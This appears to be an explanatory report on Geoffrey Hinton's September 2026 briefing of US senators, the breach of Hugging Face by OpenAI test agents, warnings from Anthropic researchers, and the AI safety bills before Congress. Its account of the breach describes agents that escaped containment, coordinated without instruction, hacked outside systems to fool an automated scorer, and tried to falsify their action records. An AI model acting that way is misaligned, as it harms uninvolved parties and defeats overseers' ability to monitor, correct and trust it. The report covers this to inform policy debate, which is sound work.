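# Geoffrey Hinton's private briefing of US senators on 16 September 2026 and the response in Congress

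## Background: Hinton and the AI alarms of summer 2026

On 16 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, held a private briefing on Capitol Hill for members of Congress about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Such briefings are closed and informal. Nobody testifies under oath, and Congress publishes no transcript. Sanders brought in three experts, the best known of whom was Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies today's AI systems. The press widely reported his warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to regulate the technology.

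Hinton had been warning about AI for more than three years, and the events of summer 2026 brought his warnings a new audience. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admitted that its software had broken into another firm's computers without anyone telling it to. In September researchers at its rival Anthropic wrote publicly that the technology they were building could kill everyone, and within days Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down.

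### Hinton, and what he is worried about

Hinton is a British-Canadian cognitive psychologist and computer scientist who pioneered neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Programmers give a neural network examples instead of writing rules for it, and a training procedure adjusts the connections a little at a time until the output improves. Nearly all current AI uses this approach, which is why journalists call Hinton the "godfather of AI", but for a long time few people expected much of it. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) admits that he missed the power of the approach when Hinton explained it to him.

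Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He had worked on AI for more than 40 years by then, CBS News reported in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* (2023). He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The progressive news site Common Dreams puts his best-known estimate at a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades.

The 10–20% figure reflects how worried Hinton, a very well-informed person, is, and is not based on a calculation. Two days before the briefing, Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton had told Australian radio that experts were guessing at the odds by instinct. He said the honest range lay somewhere well above 1% and well below 99%.

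He worries mostly about superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the same interview he said that most experts now expected AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade, and that nobody knew whether people could keep such a system under control. Part of that problem is getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its makers want, which researchers call "alignment".

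Much of the talk about the speed of AI development is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. If a company's models do much of the programming and testing for their successor, and the successor is better at that work, the generation after it arrives sooner and the people in charge have less time to examine each one. The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Bills in Congress usually define them by the computing power used to build them or by the size of the developer.

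### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online repository where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed a break-in and said the intruder was an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks without a person directing each step. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue suspected one of the leading AI companies because the agent was so sophisticated. On 21 July OpenAI said the agents were its own, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

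OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in an environment it believed would keep them off the open internet. The models got out and attacked systems unrelated to their assignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased internal research model. The company called the episode a "warning shot".

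The core of the attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI learned of its own role only about a week later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI staff found evidence that their own agents were responsible.

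OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. The same day METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released an investigation conducted with the research group Redwood Research. Until then, the public understanding had been that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

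METR also concluded that the agents broke in to get information about the automated scorer, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. Many reports had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the agents had worked out early on how to produce those. Some agents risked their own scores on experiments to collect information for the rest. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their task, but joined anyway. Others looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, with limited success. None of this helped them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to beat.

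METR acknowledged limits to its investigation. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices and looked almost entirely at 7–13 July, which left out the earlier warning signs and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove confidential material before publication, although METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed except where the text noted it. The investigators also relied heavily on AI tools to read the records and described those tools as often unreliable, so the exact counts are uncertain. The main finding, large-scale coordination that no human had asked for, is better supported because OpenAI described the same thing, though its account drew partly on METR's work. One of the three investigators was Ajeya Cotra, whom Sanders later invited to brief senators alongside Hinton.

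Nobody was hurt in the breach, and the economic damage was small. Some researchers disliked the word "rogue" because the agents were still working towards a goal that people had set. That objection is fair but not very reassuring, because OpenAI had not foreseen how its agents would pursue the goal and did not notice while they were doing it. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

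Members of Congress responded quickly with a bill and a request for a briefing. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a House bill to require a kill switch, a means of shutting down an AI model in an emergency (Stan, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, 2026). On 3 August, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing and an explanation of why nobody had caught the activity sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026).

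A week later Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 28 members of Congress in a letter demanding the relevant logs. His office announced the letter in *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI answered on 31 August by pointing to its published reports. Casar called the answer insufficient and complained that the company had still not released the logs.

### Sanders asks for a pause

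Sanders wrote to Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on 10 August, the same day as Casar, and asked them to pause AI development. Sanders (2026) cited the July break-in, the similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta, and news that scientists had for the first time used AI to create new viruses.

Sanders based his argument on the companies' own promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders asserted that the time to keep these promises had come. If the companies did not act, he wrote, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will."

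All of these promises were conditional, so the dispute is over whether the conditions had been met. Sanders's case was strongest against OpenAI. According to TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026), the company had said days earlier that it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because the model's cyber capabilities were "critical", the same word as in its 2025 promise. Still, delaying a release is a much smaller step than halting development, and OpenAI could answer that it was building the safeguards in the meantime. The virus research, though worrying, did not show that any of the three companies had reached the threshold it had set for itself.

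The threat at the end of the letter was weaker than it sounded, because Republicans controlled both chambers and Sanders sits with the Democrats. Outside Congress, however, more than 1,300 employees of leading technology firms had just signed an open letter asking governments to regulate the pace and safety of AI development. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar announced a forthcoming bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI work, under the heading *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

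### Coxon resigns, and his colleagues agree with him

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded calmer in the press admitted their fear in private. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

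The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported Coxon's view that the labs' safety work was real but too weak for the competitive pressure around it. He said researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. In a comparison of his two employers quoted by TechSpot, he said many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

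Two senior researchers who were staying at Anthropic backed him within about a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at above 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads research on how to supervise AI systems more capable than their overseers, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees tended to be the most concerned. Both statements appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

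Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low, NDTV reported, but many retellings left that out. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Marks said that people who believed all this kept working partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they thought less responsible developers would otherwise get there first.

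The warnings were open to suspicion of hype because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics had long argued that talk of world-ending power raises a company's valuation and invites rules that only the largest firms can afford. Coxon responded in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and his answer does not apply to colleagues who stayed. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared that it would under pressure to race.

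In the posts, three people with inside knowledge agreed that fear of extinction was common among AI developers, and one of them had given up money to say so. The posts establish that developers held this fear, but outsiders had no means of checking whether it was justified. Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people had given much the same warning, and judged that the difference lay in the reach of the post and the political moment.

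Others soon backed the warning. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind is arguably better evidence than Coxon's resignation, because he had been on the more optimistic side of the debate.

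### Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Hinton agrees

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive added his own warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry had to slow the rate at which it made models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that he had seen from the Hugging Face incident what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

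Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when well-known researchers first called for one. Models were then too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so he saw no good use for the extra time. He argued that by 2026 models could deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers could study those faults directly, and that even a year or two more would greatly reduce the risk.

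His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
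3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Outside evaluators make it possible to check whether a company is keeping to a slower pace, but they do not slow development themselves, and there was still no agreement on a slower pace. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so his position fell well short of what Sanders had asked for in August.

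Hinton called Amodei's warning sensible in the radio interview that Wood reported on 14 September, but his own position was stricter. He said it would be foolish to build a superintelligent system until somebody knew how to keep it under control. Asked how such a system might do irreparable harm, he mentioned engineered viruses, mass manipulation and attacks on banks, power and water. He then said that listing the methods missed the point, because there were too many to block one by one and the task was to make sure that the system never wanted to use them.

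### What members of Congress said

Members of Congress had begun to react before Amodei published. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by 11 September dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Casar told colleagues, "This is an emergency", and demanded hearings. Sanders, whose plan for a briefing had become public on 9 September, said that the people building the technology were themselves admitting the danger.

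Two senators criticized OpenAI directly. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman "with serious alarm" on 9 September, objecting to the company's reported restrictions on independent auditing of the July failures (Blumenthal 2026). METR's account partly supports him, since OpenAI did set the scope of the investigation. But METR also praised the company for being forthcoming and for extending the researchers' access when they asked for more data.

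Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 10 September. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless". He also wrote that three Anthropic researchers had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, but only Hubinger had given that number. In CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

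Some lawmakers did not want to hurry. Moran, co-author of the kill-switch bill, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. The top Democrat on one congressional committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who brought extreme predictions to the lawmaker's office usually damaged their own credibility. The same lawmaker still favoured a select committee, because its staff could learn about AI on behalf of other members.

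Congressional leaders said little about AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of a broader effort. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to back a select committee if his party won the majority in November. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, called AI a top priority for the next Congress, which would not sit until January 2027. Common Dreams quoted Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, as saying that the Senate committee responsible for technology policy had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. The House had four working days left before the election, all in the week of Sanders's briefing, followed by a six-week recess.

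## AI bills and party positions in Congress on the eve of the briefing

On 15 September 2026, the day before the briefing, members of Congress had five main proposals for regulating frontier models, three of which they had formally introduced. Sanders and Casar had published only a summary of theirs, and a small group of senators was still negotiating the fifth in private. None had got beyond a committee. The sponsors disagreed about who should judge whether a model is safe and what the government could do about an unsafe one. They also disagreed about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

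| Proposal and sponsors | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Who enforces it | Effect on state laws | Stage on 15 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; heavier duties for richer companies | Public safety frameworks, outside audits, incident reports | Commerce Department, US Attorney General, state attorneys general | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | In House committees since July |
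| AI Kill Switch Act: Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Developers of the most powerful systems | A working means of slowing or shutting down a model; incident reports | Department of Homeland Security | No override reported | In the House since July |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers of advanced systems, defined by training computation | Government testing of models | Energy Department | No override reported | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
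| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Anyone developing superintelligence or "advanced" AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence; a pause on advanced AI | A new cabinet-level agency | None in the summary | Summary only |
| Untitled Senate bill: Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Developers of the most advanced models | Designing products to prevent catastrophic risks | Federal government, with appeal to the courts | Overrides state laws on certain risks | Private negotiation, no public text |

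### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed of the proposals on 23 July, together with two more members from each party. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to AI models whose makers used more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train them. Its duties grow with the size of the company:

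- Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases a new one. It must also tell the Commerce Department about a serious safety failure, such as losing control of a model, within 72 hours of learning of it.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and follow it. An outside auditor checks each year that it has done so.
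- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a verification organisation that holds a government licence. The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its own staff use.

The annual audit is a weak check on its own, because a company with an undemanding framework can pass by following it. Only the verifiers judge whether the framework is good enough. They have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident could involve a weapon the model helped someone build, a crime it committed without human oversight, or its escape from control.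 Hinton had said that experts were guessing at the odds of the worst outcomes, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree about the same model.

The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers, although Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described it mainly as a requirement for public frameworks. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional objections. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully defied one could go to prison for ten years.

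These orders would be the only lawful way for any part of the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, a limit that protects companies. In a commentary on an earlier draft, the legal research group LawAI objected to the use of legally doubtful powers that were not written for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process. It wanted Congress to settle the matter by statute as soon as possible.

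The bill would probably not have revealed OpenAI's July failure any sooner. The 72-hour deadline starts when a company has good reason to believe an incident has happened, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the failure the day after its staff found the evidence. The bigger problem was that OpenAI had not noticed what its agents were doing. A verifier with access to the company's internal systems might have spotted the weak monitoring beforehand.

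Verification would take a long time to start, though, because the largest companies would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the Commerce Department licensed the first one. Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks, so if Trump had signed the bill on the day of the briefing, the first would have been due in September 2027. The bill sets no waiting period for the emergency powers.

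The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the science committee also had jurisdiction over parts of it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Its sponsors presented it as a first step. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect". He wanted a bill that could pass the current Congress and that the president would sign. Trahan told a conference in Washington on 15 September that the bill should "just be the start".

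### Shutdown orders and government testing

Lieu and Moran's narrower kill-switch bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu explained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these means after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Such an order would require an incident in which a developer loses control of a model, or unintended conduct by a model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Companies would also have to report incidents. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the maximum penalty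 as $20 million per violation.

The sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) started work on it before the OpenAI breach became public. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. News reports later linked the bill to the breach, and its sponsors used the breach to argue for it.

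The Homeland Security power would apply to smaller disasters than the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act. The Hugging Face breach did little harm, so it might not have met the FRONTIER Act's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would probably have counted as a loss of control under the kill-switch bill. However, a shutdown mechanism helps only once someone knows it is needed, and in July OpenAI found out late.

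The two House bills would also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department the sole power to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, and this would apply despite any other law that did not expressly refer to that power. Congress could pass both bills only after deciding which department would be in charge. Trahan favoured the Commerce Department because it would do the work "out in the open where the public can see it" rather than inside the national security apparatus.

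Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the government itself to test AI models. They introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and developers who refused to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers might have to hand over their code, their training data and the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves (PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). The tests would assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control.

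The Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz of Texas chairs, had taken no recorded action on the bill since receiving it. On 15 September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley told Roll Call, more mildly, that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued.

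Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed a much weaker bill. Their Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams reported alongside the Sanders–Casar plan, would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents.

### The Sanders–Casar ban and pause

Sanders and Casar promised a bill on 3 September but did not unveil it until 23 September, so on the eve of the briefing their colleagues had only a short summary to judge. According to the summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for safe development and a process for reviewing models.

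The agency would have cabinet rank and take advice from a board of experts. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company or revoking its right to do business. The government would also have to seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

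The summary's weak point was its overly broad definition of the AI to be banned. Sanders's announcement described a ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence, but the summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. That is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, and AI companies could reasonably have argued that it included models they already sold. The summary also did not define "advanced" AI, so nobody could tell which projects would have to stop.

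Casar argued for the bill by saying that AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the bill's support could not be estimated without a full text. It added that Sanders evidently saw an audience for much more aggressive policy, and that opposition to data centres had already put him on the same side as former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

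### The private Senate negotiations

John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It mattered more than the other bills in the short term because Thune decides what the Senate votes on and Cruz chairs the committee that would consider it first.

It was also the bill in Semafor's 10 September report, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, where Gold (2026) wrote that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, identifies the negotiators in that report as Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune. LaCasse also relays the claim that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill. The resignation may have sped up the talks, but they were well under way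 before it. Klobuchar had said on 30 July that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess, according to Whitford (2026), in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*. Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on one the two had got through committee in the previous Congress.

The senators had not published a text, so outsiders knew the terms mainly from *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), which relied on unnamed Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal would stop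 states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. The negotiators were still discussing all of these terms, including how much power the government would have.

It was not clear that the bill would address Hinton's main worry, that an AI system could escape human control. Cruz said publicly that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which mostly involve people misusing AI. A power to block releases would also not have prevented the July breach, because OpenAI attributed most of that activity to a model it had not released.

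According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it. The choice affects how useful the power to block models would be, because a government that relied on a company's own tests would rarely have the evidence to overrule it.

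AI companies were divided over the talks. Punchbowl reported that the senators had been close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a summary in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*. Anthropic wanted the law to require public disclosure of the risks from its systems, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to halt models.

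By 14 September OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the sceptics said the negotiations risked letting the industry police itself. OpenAI also told Reuters that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements because it was concerned that AI could speed up its own development. OpenAI's support does not show whether the bill was strict, because a company can want national rules for safety, to replace state laws, or to avoid harsher rules.

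### The dispute over state laws

Republicans had been trying to override state AI laws for more than a year. In 2025 they proposed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation as part of a budget package. The Senate voted almost unanimously to remove Cruz's version of it, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). In June 2026 the White House offered to support child-safety and other technology bills in exchange for preemption, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). The administration therefore wanted Congress to pass an AI law, even though Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies.

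LawAI reported that Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat willing to support preemption before he persuaded Trahan. She wrote that news of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had moved her. Their first draft appeared in June as part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated what happens after a model is released, including companion chatbots, and applied laws that cover all businesses (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

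The preemption section of the FRONTIER Act, the bill they introduced in July, has no end date, although Roll Call was still reporting the three-year limit on 15 September. The section covers fewer subjects than the June draft did. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, submitting to outside audits or reporting incidents. They could still protect children, regulate how businesses and the public use AI, and decide what their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could sue companies to enforce the federal rules.

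The state laws most at risk were California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate frontier developers and impose much the same requirements as the FRONTIER Act. RAISE, for instance, has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The FRONTIER Act forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and lawyers could argue about whether "new" spares laws already in force. If it does not, states would lose their rules on safety frameworks immediately, while companies would have a year to comply with the federal replacement.

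Supporters argued that companies develop a model once and sell it everywhere, so they need one set of rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, preferred uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork". Opponents wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups made this argument to Senate leaders in a letter dated 16 September, the day of the briefing. They asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies and included the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, was one of Sanders's three experts.

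The case for uniform rules is reasonable if the federal rules are at least as strong as the state laws, and on paper the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers and verification scheme are stronger. But the Act's strength depends on the Commerce Department, which would write the detailed requirements and decide whether to issue an emergency order. If an administration did not want to use those powers, states could not act in its place. That was a realistic concern in September 2026, given what the president was saying about AI risk.

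### Where Trump and the congressional leaders stood

Trump dismissed the warnings on Monday 14 September, posting that the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and comparing it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He wrote that tough regulation would bankrupt the companies whose leaders were asking for it, and that China would do nothing to hold AI back. In another post that day, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

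Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was calmer but reached a similar conclusion. He told CNN on 13 September that Congress should not smother American innovation, and two days later he called the fear that AI would wipe out humanity overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies, adding that they should slow down if they wanted to. He ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". He said he and Trump were summoning AI executives to a White House meeting, possibly within a week.

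Republican senators were more open to legislation but did not expect it soon. Roll Call recorded their positions on 15 September:

- Thune thought his bill with Klobuchar was the "right approach" but did not know whether it would get "any traction".
- John Barrasso of Wyoming, his deputy, said that no proposal was far enough along for a vote, and mentioned the short timetable and other priorities.
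- Cruz said his committee was working hard on a possible markup, a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. He did not know whether the two parties would agree.
- Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, disputed Trump's word "hoax". He wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, in something like a Manhattan Project, after which Congress could write some of them into law and punish companies that broke them.

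Senate Republicans had their weekly policy lunch that day, a week after Coxon's resignation, and several of them said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

Democrats wanted stronger rules but had not agreed on a bill. Cantwell told the Senate on 15 September that Congress should stop letting the industry do what it wanted, and called for strong federal standards with independent testing. She had said earlier that she was committed to developing a federal standard "that works", but she opposed preemption if the standard was too weak. She had given the negotiators her views in the past but was not part of the talks. Her absence was a problem for Thune and Cruz because she had been the lead Democratic negotiator in both of the previous year's fights over preemption, according to *Cantwell signals openness to AI framework*.

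On 14 September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing about AI, even though some Democrats disliked her bill because of its preemption clause. Lieu, the vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, was promoting his own bill. No party leader in either chamber had backed the pause Sanders wanted.

### The arguments for and against federal rules

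The best argument for federal rules is that even sincere companies cannot solve this problem alone. Johnson's advice to slow down if they wanted to does not address their stated reason for carrying on, that a rival would get ahead. Competition law also limits what they can agree among themselves, as Amodei had pointed out. A law that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage of being careful, at least within the United States.

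Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories argued that voluntary promises of transparency reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", so safety standards and audits should both be compulsory. The July breach supports their argument, because it harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Obernolte and other Republican sponsors said that clear national rules would help American companies stay in the lead.

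The opposing case is strongest against a pause. An American law binds companies that operate in the United States, and Chinese developers could use a pause to catch up. If they did, the most powerful systems might belong to a government that had accepted no limits, and the world would be no safer. A pause would also delay benefits, and one with no fixed end could last for years if the new agency was slow to write its rules. Sanders and Casar proposed seeking international agreements, but their summary did not make the domestic pause conditional on getting one.

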